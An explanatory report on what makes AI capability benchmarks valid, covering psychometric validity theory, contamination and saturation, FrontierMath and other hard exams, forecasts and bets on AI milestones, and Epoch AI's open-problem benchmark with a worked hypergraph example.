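# What counts as a valid measure of AI capability in hard intellectual tasks

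## What does it mean for a test of AI to be valid?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks resemble school exams, with hundreds or thousands of questions that have known answers, and a score given as a percentage. The best systems now score so high on many of these that researchers have turned to harder tests, such as solving open mathematical problems, writing fiction and running companies. People draw conclusions from the results of all these tests, and validity is the degree to which evidence supports those conclusions.

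The concept of test validity comes from psychology and education. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, describes a century of disagreement over the word's meaning, which ended in a definition that the American professional associations for testing share. Under that definition, validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of test scores. The psychologist Samuel Messick likewise held, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, that validity is a property of a score's meaning rather than of the test itself. The same score can therefore be good evidence for a modest conclusion but not for a more ambitious one.

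### Performance, capability and achievement

Performance is what a system did on a particular occasion, such as solving 15 problems out of 20. Capability is what it can do under stated conditions, such as a set amount of time, certain tools and a fixed number of attempts. People can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from performance. They can overestimate it if the system has memorised an answer and performs well without the capability the question was meant to test. They can also underestimate it if the system can do a task but is unlikely to succeed on any one try. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which the highest scores came from answers that the models rarely produced.

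Achievement is different again, because a theorem or a novel becomes a recognised achievement partly through other people checking it, reading it, buying it or building on it.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark performance as if it were capability, so a model that scores well on mathematics questions is considered good at mathematics. But hardly anyone outside the field cares about a particular set of questions; they care whether the system can do the mathematics needed to complete a tax return or price insurance, or teach mathematics to a child.

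"Mathematical ability" in that wide sense is a construct, the quality that a test is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to show in their test performance. Psychologists contrast it with a criterion, which they can measure directly. The share of questions in a certain linear algebra textbook that a system answers correctly is a criterion, whereas mathematical reasoning is a construct that can only be measured indirectly.

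### What an Olympiad score shows about reasoning

Suppose an AI system solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two conclusions from this result: that the system can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, and that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They consider the first reasonable because, in their view, Olympiad problems often use undergraduate techniques, and they consider the second a much bigger leap. This is somewhat generous to the textbook claim, since the Olympiad keeps to school-level algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and contestants don't need a course in linear algebra. But anyone who doubts that claim can check it quickly by giving the system the textbook questions, whereas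 no such simple test exists for expert reasoning.

Psychologists have names for the different sorts of evidence that might close the gap.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure. According to Cronbach and Meehl, testers establish it by defining the full set of relevant tasks and sampling from it systematically. Olympiad problems are a fair sample for measuring how well an AI solves Olympiad problems, but they cover only a small part of reasoning, which Salaudeen and colleagues say also includes common sense, adapting to new circumstances and monitoring one's own thinking.

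A test has criterion validity when its scores agree with an independent standard that people already trust. This is called concurrent validity if the tester measures the standard at about the same time as the test, and predictive validity if the tester measures it later. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks but uses a block test because the score predicts something that does matter. An Olympiad score would have predictive validity for research if the systems that scored higher this year proved more useful to mathematicians next year, even if nobody could say what the Olympiad measures.

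Two more kinds of evidence help show whether a test measures its intended construct. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct, so systems that do well on the Olympiad should also do well on other tests of reasoning. It has discriminant validity if its scores do not correlate with things the construct excludes. If Olympiad scores rose and fell with how much text a system had memorised, they would be poor evidence of reasoning, even if they agreed closely with other mathematics tests.

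Salaudeen and colleagues add external validity, whether the result holds in other settings and formats, and consequential validity, which concerns the effects of relying on the test. Rewarding Olympiad scores might, for example, draw research away from other kinds of reasoning. The evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. A tester who claims only that a system solves Olympiad problems has measured that ability directly, but still needs to show that the test covers the range of such problems and, if the claim extends beyond the test conditions, that the result holds there too. Claiming that the system reasons requires evidence for nearly every kind of validity listed here.

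Existing benchmarks do rather badly on discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different constructs, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. The team also tried to predict which questions each model would get right, using either a single ability score across two benchmarks or a separate score for each. Separate scores hardly improved the predictions, and the improvement was no larger when one benchmark was for reasoning and the other for knowledge than when both were for reasoning. The way benchmarks collect and mark answers (multiple choice, exact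 matching, or grading by another language model) was a better predictor of which ones would agree than the name of the construct was.

Part of this may simply reflect the tendency of stronger models to do better at everything, which Desai and colleagues did not remove before comparing. Kearns found a similar problem when researchers apply the statistical models that psychologists use on human test scores to language models. The main "ability" these methods identify largely reflects the language model's size. Agreement between two mathematics benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since large models would score highest on both even if the benchmarks had little to do with each other. Kearns hopes that combining many flawed mathematics benchmarks will average out their errors. This works if the errors are independent, but if most of the benchmarks share a format or draw on the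 same published problems, the errors go in the same direction and averaging does not remove them.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick divided the threats to a test's validity into two kinds. A test can leave out part of the construct, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation, or something outside the construct can affect the score, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. Messick thought every assessment suffers from both to some extent.

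The Olympiad leaves out much of what mathematicians do. Contestants do not choose the question or work on it for months, and they know that a solution exists. Less obvious omissions appear in a test's details. Bean and colleagues point to the AIME, an American contest that forbids calculators and uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which gave language models trouble.

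A test score can be too low or too high for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of mathematical competence on which students often go wrong because they misread the question, so a low score may not indicate weak mathematics. Similarly, a benchmark for language models may require answers in a strict computer format and mark a correct solution wrong because of a misplaced bracket. Messick describes a sight-reading test for musicians in which some performers score too high because they already know the piece.

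Deciding what lies outside a construct takes judgement. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers counted it as part of a broader construct they called "mathematical power". Whether a correct but almost unreadable proof should lose marks depends on which construct the test is meant to measure.

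### Contamination and saturation

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the AI system's training data, or in search results the system can reach. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on so much text from the internet that published questions get in by accident. A subtler form of contamination arises when developers spend years improving their methods against one popular benchmark, and the methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. According to Bean and colleagues, GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, was probably contaminated, since models did markedly worse when other researchers gave them new problems of the same kind. In a 1955 discussion of coaching, Cronbach and Meehl relayed a way to judge such cases. A pupil's score still means something after coaching if the pupil's schoolwork improves too, but the test is a poor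 measure if only the score improves.

Saturation is a different problem, in which the top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading scores are both too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores cluster at a lower level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new generation of models may end.

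They measure the bunching by dividing the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. They call the result R and define an index S = exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on one technical choice. Akhtar and colleagues computed the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that very large tests would not dominate. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 87%. The test has an index of 0.87 and counts as highly saturated if it is treated as having about 32 questions, but its index is about 0.01 if all 1,000 are counted. When they compared the two methods, the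 order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same band. The order therefore deserves more trust than the figure of 29. Some of those 29 may also be cases of stagnation, because the index does not account for how high the scores are.

Small tests and old tests were the most likely to saturate. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to be sure. Saturation is not always a defect. If the leading systems all score near the top of a valid test, they can do the task, and researchers need a harder test.

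### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

These practical questions depend on a philosophical question about what a word like "reasoning" refers to when people apply it to a machine. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three answers from the theory of human testing.

The causal account is the most demanding. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. To validate a mathematics benchmark this way, researchers would have to find what mathematical ability consists of inside the model and show that changes in it change the score. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict at present. Researchers studying the internals of language models have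 traced narrow operations such as addition, but nothing that corresponds convincingly to reasoning. A defender of the account could define the capability as the behaviour itself, but would then have to give up the causal claim, because a model's behaviour on one set of tasks does not cause its behaviour on another.

Messick, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, asked instead whether the evidence justifies the inferences people draw from a score. Suppose a journal wants to use an AI system to check proofs and relies on the system's Olympiad score. On this inferential account, the journal would have to defend each step: that the grading was right, that the problems represent Olympiad problems in general, that skill at them carries over to checking research papers, and that the consequences of the system's mistakes are tolerable. It would not have to settle whether mathematical ability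 exists inside the machine. Freiesleben objects that the account also gives little help in working out what mathematical ability is, and notes that Kane accepted the need for something more when dealing with theoretical constructs.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in what they called a nomological network, a web of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Their example was temperature, which began as the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. Thermometer readings roughly matched that feeling, then proved more consistent. By the time physicists had a theory that explained why mercury expands, the original standard, human touch, hardly mattered.

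Freiesleben prefers this account and turns it into a procedure. The designers of a mathematics benchmark would first write down which tasks make up mathematical ability (say, calculating, finding proofs and spotting errors in them), which other capabilities should correlate with it, and which should not. Next they would build a test for each task, check that independently made tests of the same task agree, and combine the results into a weighted score. Then they would compare the correlations across many models with their predictions. Where the two conflict, either the tests or the theory must change, and the data alone do not show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature.

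Borsboom and colleagues had objected that few, if any, psychological terms belong to a network of relationships rich enough to fix their meaning, and that correlations do not establish validity, however large. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can give a language model as many as they like. He adds that a real causal structure would produce correlations anyway, so checking for them is at least a necessary step. The first reply is only half convincing, because estimating a correlation requires many different test-takers as well as many tests, and Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from just 31 families of related models. The network approach is probably still the best of the three for deciding what a claim about "mathematical reasoning" means, but it is unnecessary for the claim that a system solved a particular problem.

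### What benchmark designers do in practice

Few designers have worked to any of these standards. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then assessed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Nearly every paper had a weakness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer scores only if it is identical to the stored one. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so these percentages are approximate. The review also does not cover benchmarks that companies release without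 peer review.

From this Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations:

1. Define what the test measures. 78.2% of the papers gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested notions.
2. Measure that and nothing else. 21.1% of the benchmarks required a special answer format, which can itself defeat a model.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. 12.3% used only whatever data was readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part.
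4. Admit the limits of reused material. 42.6% took data from earlier benchmarks.
5. Prepare for contamination, by testing for it and by keeping some questions back.
6. Use statistics to compare models. Only 16.0% did.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for want of the capability or for some other reason.
8. Argue for the test's validity. 53.4% offered some evidence.

Bean and colleagues tried the list out on GSM8K. The benchmark's makers had written new questions, explained what they were testing and reported results over repeated runs, but they had not analysed the errors or held back questions to guard against contamination. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but were less satisfied with its use as a measure of logical reasoning.

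## Why measure AI by open problems, literature and companies?

GSM8K was difficult for AI only briefly. In 2021 OpenAI's AI scored 55% on it, a little below the 60% scored by children aged nine to 12, and the researchers were elated, according to an October 2026 account in the newspaper Mint. By 2023 the test was easy for OpenAI's top model, which also scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In mid-2023 that model solved 23% of the hardest high-school competition problems, but by the end of 2024 the company's main model scored 95% on the same exam. Models later achieved perfect scores on the AIME. When Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, sat that contest as a student, only nine of the 8,586 entrants got everything right.

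### Two exams that were supposed to last

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with more than 60 mathematicians on a much harder exam. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. A program checks the answers. These are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six leading models tested in 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems, when top models scored over 90% on GSM8K.

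Epoch later sorted the problems into four tiers, with research-level mathematics in Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems (31%), up from the previous record of 19%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. After GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% on FrontierMath, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that Epoch's team expected saturation within a year or two. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for that model.

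OpenAI calls Tier 4 saturated, and it nearly is for the best system in OpenAI's comparison, which scored 97.6% by solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. But the other four models scored between 73.2% and 87.8%, so the test can still rank weaker systems. The five scores are too spread out to meet Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation.

Some of the rise may come from corrections to the exam. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review that about one in 20 contained errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the corrected version released that June. In Tier 4 alone, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed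 seven. A system could have been marked wrong for a correct solution to a faulty problem, so scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable.

Contamination was another worry, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the questions and solutions. As a check, Epoch withheld 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20 and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so access does not seem to have inflated that score.

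The other exam, Humanity's Last Exam, covers dozens of subjects, with questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in January 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, although that model had tools. The data company Scale AI, which made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, describes it in *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* as the last academic exam of its kind for AI. The same page cautions that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that AI could do research on its own.

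In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) argue that benchmarks saturate because models have improved and because many test questions are probably in the training data. Keeping the questions secret helps only with the second cause. An exam with an answer key is also limited to questions that somebody has already answered.

### Milestones named in advance

People had been proposing harder tests for years before these exams became too easy for AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts in the autumn of 2023. They asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. One task was to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium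 Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Another was to write a work of fiction, long or short, that was "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list".

The researchers expected the mathematical task to take longest, with an even chance of success only after 27 years, around 2050. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Other forecasters were also too cautious. In 2025 the median forecast from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Only 23% of the experts expected FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030. The institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that experts had underestimated progress on three earlier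 benchmarks. A few people were too optimistic. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance of a Millennium solution in 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

The predicted dates were poor guides, and they depended on the question's wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the forecast was an even chance within 17 years under one phrasing and within 34 years under another. But the list of tasks is still useful. The researchers named the Millennium problems in 2023, so the problems weren't picked afterwards to make AI look good.

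The bestseller is harder to judge. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of an AI writing one by 2059, and that in 2019 the date was 2034. By the 2023 survey it was around 2030, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Both accounts describe the milestone as an AI writing a bestseller, but Grace and colleagues asked about a book good enough to become one. Sales depend on more than quality, since a good enough novel might sell badly because no publisher promoted it, and a poor one might sell well because readers were curious about a book by a machine. The New York Times list therefore cannot settle whether AI has reached the milestone, and nobody has proposed another test.

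### A bet and a business test

On 30 December 2024 two well-known commentators on AI staked money on a similar list. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, explain, Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if it can and Brundage pays $20,000 if it can't. Four of the tasks are things one might expect of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert's skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four would stretch the ablest people:

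- "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction"
- "Oscar-caliber screenplays"
- "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries"
- the conversion of arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The first three must involve little or no human help. A panel of judges chosen by agreement will decide the outcome, and the bet has a year left. In 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten by the end of that year.

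The word "caliber" sensibly removes the need for an actual prize, since an AI might not be eligible for one, but judges must then guess what a prize committee would have thought. "Paradigm-shifting" is worse, because a discovery shifts a paradigm only when other scientists change how they work, which can take decades. Even an excellent discovery made in 2027 might not have shifted anything by the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute used similar language in a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI writes "Pulitzer Prize-worthy novels", does years of research in weeks and finds new cures for cancer. The institute reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance by 2030, but a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the same panel, thinks it misreported the answers. Even if the figure is right, we can infer little from it about the novels, because it covers the whole scenario.

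The mathematical task mentions no prize and is much clearer, but Marcus and Brundage still had to revise it after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. They narrowed it to 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics, that build only on results computers can already check or can reach with little extra reading. Success means converting all 20. If the chances are independent, a system with a 95% chance on each paper would convert all 20 only about 36% of the time. The Millennium task requires only one success, so a system with just a 5% chance on each of 20 open problems would solve at least one about 64% of the time. Because the first rule tests reliability and the second tests whether a system can ever succeed, neither result can substitute for the other.

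Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later became head of AI at Microsoft, wanted to test what AI can achieve in the world. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he proposed telling an AI to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", with an investment of $100,000. The AI would have to invent a product, plan the business, find manufacturers and put the item on sale (Fortune, 2023). In January 2026 Suleyman still spoke of the test as a milestone to watch for, and had added that the AI must make the money legally (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

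Suleyman's test sets a numerical target, while the bet relies on adjectives, but the number is still ambiguous. "Make $1 million" could mean sales or profit, and a shop can sell $1 million of goods at a loss. The result also depends on luck. Someone who stakes $100,000 at fair odds on a tenfold win has a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million, and a risky product can work in much the same way. As with the bestseller, success also depends on whether other people buy.

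### What makes a good task

Benchmark designers have come to similar tasks while looking for replacements for their older ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmark tasks can no longer have all four of the properties they used to have: being text-only, being easy to grade, being short enough for an expert to finish in hours, and being done better by experts than by AI. Experts have not solved open mathematical problems, fiction is hard to grade, and running a company is both hard to grade and slow. Where grading is difficult, Epoch suggests using the judging that people already do for one another, as when official Olympiad judges marked AI solutions in 2025. A short-story contest could work the same way.

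Six properties seem worth looking for in a task, and most of them respond to problems with exams. The task should leave room for a better system to get a better result. It should have no known answer, so that the answer cannot already be in training data. It also needs a reliable check, and FrontierMath's errors show that expert review of an answer key may not be enough. For some open problems, a program can instead test a proposed solution against the problem's conditions, as in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*.

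The task should also be worth doing outside the test. A new theorem is useful to mathematicians even if proving it is weak evidence of the system's general ability. Human scores help readers interpret the AI's score, as the children's 60% did for the AI's 55% in 2021. Finally, other researchers should be able to repeat the test and get a similar result.

These properties conflict. Once someone publishes a solution to an open problem, later systems can look it up, so researchers cannot repeat the test fairly. Work in a real business is valuable because it involves real customers and suppliers, but they won't behave the same way twice. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and suggests that such tests may be repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks.

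The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume a real open problem, a finished piece of writing and a company that trades with real customers.

| Property | Mathematics | Literature | Company building |
|---|---|---|---|
| No low ceiling | Good: problems range from modest results to ones that have defeated everyone for decades | Good: writing has no top mark, though judges may disagree more about the very best | Good: profit has no fixed maximum, though the size of the market limits any one business |
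| No known answer | Good: nobody has a solution to leak, though an overlooked paper may contain most of one | Fair: there is no single right answer, but a system can imitate or copy existing books | Fair: there is no answer key, but a system can copy a business that already works |
| Reliable check | Good if a computer can check the solution; fair if experts must read a long proof | Poor: competent readers disagree, and sales also reflect marketing | Fair: accounts can establish the profit, but not how much of it was luck |
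| Worth outside the test | Good: other mathematicians can use the result, though some problems matter much more than others | Good: people can enjoy the work, if it finds readers | Fair: customers get something they will pay for, but a company can also profit by misleading them |
| Human comparison | Fair: people have failed to solve the problem, but often only a few have tried | Good: people and AI can write to the same brief for judges who don't know which is which | Fair: there are many human founders, but few start with the same money, product and market |
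| Repeatability | Poor: a published solution spoils the problem, and the next one may be easier or harder | Fair: researchers can set the same brief again, but new judges may have different tastes | Poor: each attempt takes months and money, and the market changes in the meantime |

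## What does solving an unsolved mathematical problem show?

A report that AI has solved an open problem means little until we know how hard people had worked on the problem and how much they wanted the answer. Epoch AI tries to establish both in advance for the problems in its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems. The benchmark started with 14 problems in January 2026 and grew to 50 in July.

### How Epoch chooses and checks the problems

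Working mathematicians propose the problems, usually from their own research. For the January version, they also estimated how many colleagues had seriously tried each problem (two to four for some, as many as 50 to 100 for others) and how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. These times ranged from a few weeks to ten years. Epoch AI reported the mathematicians' warning that the guesses might be no better than noise.

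Three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, form an editorial board that reviews the proposals for notability, meaning how much other mathematicians would care about a solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

- Moderately interesting: someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
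- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper solved a problem like this, but few people outside the subfield would take an interest.
- Major advance: the typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to understand at least the outline of the solution.
- Breakthrough: the typical mathematician would want to know about the result even if it was outside their own area, and it might be one of the year's best in all of mathematics.

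If more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lower one.

Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch can write one without knowing the answer because checking a solution is often far easier than finding it. One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Nobody knew of such a grid, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments.

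Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check infinitely many cases. For these, Epoch has the model write an algorithm and runs it on specific numbers that have no known construction and are too large for brute-force search. A few verifiers accept strong numerical evidence, such as factoring a huge number faster than known methods should allow. Epoch tests the verifiers on easier, already solved versions of the problems.

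Epoch runs leading models on each problem four times, with a limit of one million tokens (word fragments) of output per run. The models can search the web, run Python code and use a command line. When a verifier accepts an answer, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch adds it to the total. Epoch then retires the problem, because a published solution would spoil it as a test. Epoch doesn't report a percentage score, which would make little sense when the list shrinks each time someone solves a problem.

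The number of unsolved problems that AI has solved depends on who gets the credit. At the end of July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it at three. In August Epoch provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people and Anthropic's model Claude had found together, bringing the total to at least four. That month, people using AI also found a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries described by the Mathieu group M23, a problem whose solution Epoch had rated a major advance in January. Epoch AI (2026) first marked it as solved by humans, because one member of the team said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Five weeks later Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It applied the label to several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses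 that allow only two categories. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* had reported in August that AI had yet to solve anything in the top two tiers. Whether that was still true in September depended largely on how M23 was classified.

### The hypergraph problem

The first problem to be solved, in March 2026, came from Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. It was a conjecture that Brian and Paul Larson had made in a 2019 paper and failed to prove then and in several later attempts.

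A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points, called edges, of any size. We can choose some of the edges and count the points that lie in exactly one of them. For example, a hypergraph could have five points and the edges {1,2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4,5} and {1,5}. If we choose the first and third edges, points 1, 2, 4 and 5 each lie in one chosen edge and point 3 lies in two, so the count is four, which is the highest that any choice of edges gives.

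Brian wanted to know how many points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in some edge and the count never exceeds n. The maximum is called H(n). The example shows that H(4) is at least 5, but mathematicians already had a general construction with kₙ points, where k₁ = 1 and

kₙ = ⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊n/2⌋ + k_⌊(n+1)/2⌋

The brackets in the formula for kₙ mean rounding down. The formula gives eight points for n = 4 and 60 for n = 20. The task was to beat kₙ by a constant factor, so that H(n) ≥ c·kₙ for some c greater than 1, and the improvement had to be visible already at n = 15.

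According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, a model had to submit a Python function that takes n and returns a suitable hypergraph, running within ten minutes on an ordinary laptop for n up to 100. Small cases are easy to check because a hypergraph with 20 edges allows about a million choices of edges, and a computer can try them all. Passing at selected values of n does not prove the claim for every n, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro also wrote up its argument, and Brian confirmed the solution. Reservoir's *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* lists a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

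Kevin Barreto and Liam Price prompted the model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the same model had solved none of the open problems in Epoch's own first evaluation, so the result depended on who was using the model and how. Once Epoch had finished its harness (the software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools), Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.4 each solved the problem in two runs out of four, and Claude Opus 4.6 in one. Three older models each failed all four runs, but this is fairly weak evidence that any one of them can't solve the problem, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail four times in a row in about 32% of cases.

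Brian rated the problem moderately interesting before anyone had solved it. He thought about ten mathematicians knew it well, five to ten had seriously tried it, and an expert might need one to three months to solve it. He expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialty journal. He later called the AI's solution "exciting". He had wondered whether such an approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* notes that his plan to publish the solution, perhaps with further work prompted by the AI's ideas, matched his earlier assessment.

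On 31 July, Epoch removed the problem from the benchmark after deciding in hindsight that it was not notable enough. Its age alone would have disqualified it under the July definition, since Brian and Larson posed it in 2019. In March, Epoch had removed another problem for which an AI had also produced a solution, because no solution to it would have been publishable in its own right. Both decisions may well be correct, but people look harder at a problem once AI has solved it. Unless Epoch reviews the unsolved problems just as strictly, its list will understate what AI can do.

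### What the format leaves out

Romik illustrates the benchmark's main bias with the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero), apart from a well-understood set, all lie on one particular line. A model could disprove the hypothesis by giving the location of a single zero off the line, which a program could check by calculation. To prove it, the model would have to rule out such a zero among infinitely many, which a program could not do by checking zeros one at a time.

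Epoch would not have included the disproof either, because it leaves out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution. The mathematicians were right in this case, since Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. The most famous problem that AI has helped to solve therefore did not qualify for a benchmark of open problems.

The same requirement biases the list towards constructions and counterexamples, and towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch concedes that AI may be especially well suited to such problems, so progress on them could overstate its ability elsewhere in mathematics. Requiring proofs in Lean would avoid the bias, but Epoch decided against it, partly because some areas of mathematics are hard to express in Lean and partly to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalising. It has since added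 a companion benchmark that does use Lean, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The benchmark contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model may either prove or disprove each one on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%).

Some of the open problems may have no solution. Epoch estimates that the share is very likely at least 10% and probably below 40%, or between five and 20 of the 50. A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but no submission could show that no such object exists. Other problems may have solutions that are too large to check, and Epoch dropped one in September for that reason. Litt points out that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

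Litt also warned that some verifiers might test something weaker than the real question. In July, Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was about surfaces. The other, a pilot problem rated a breakthrough, was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, which means that passing the string through itself once would untie it.

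Most of the answer may also already be in print. While testing GPT-5.4 Pro on the older FrontierMath exam, Epoch found that the model had apparently solved one of the hardest problems using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Epoch said in January that it would attach a caveat to any open problem solved this way, but not to a solution that adapted known results in new ways, since much human research does that too.

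### The unit distance result

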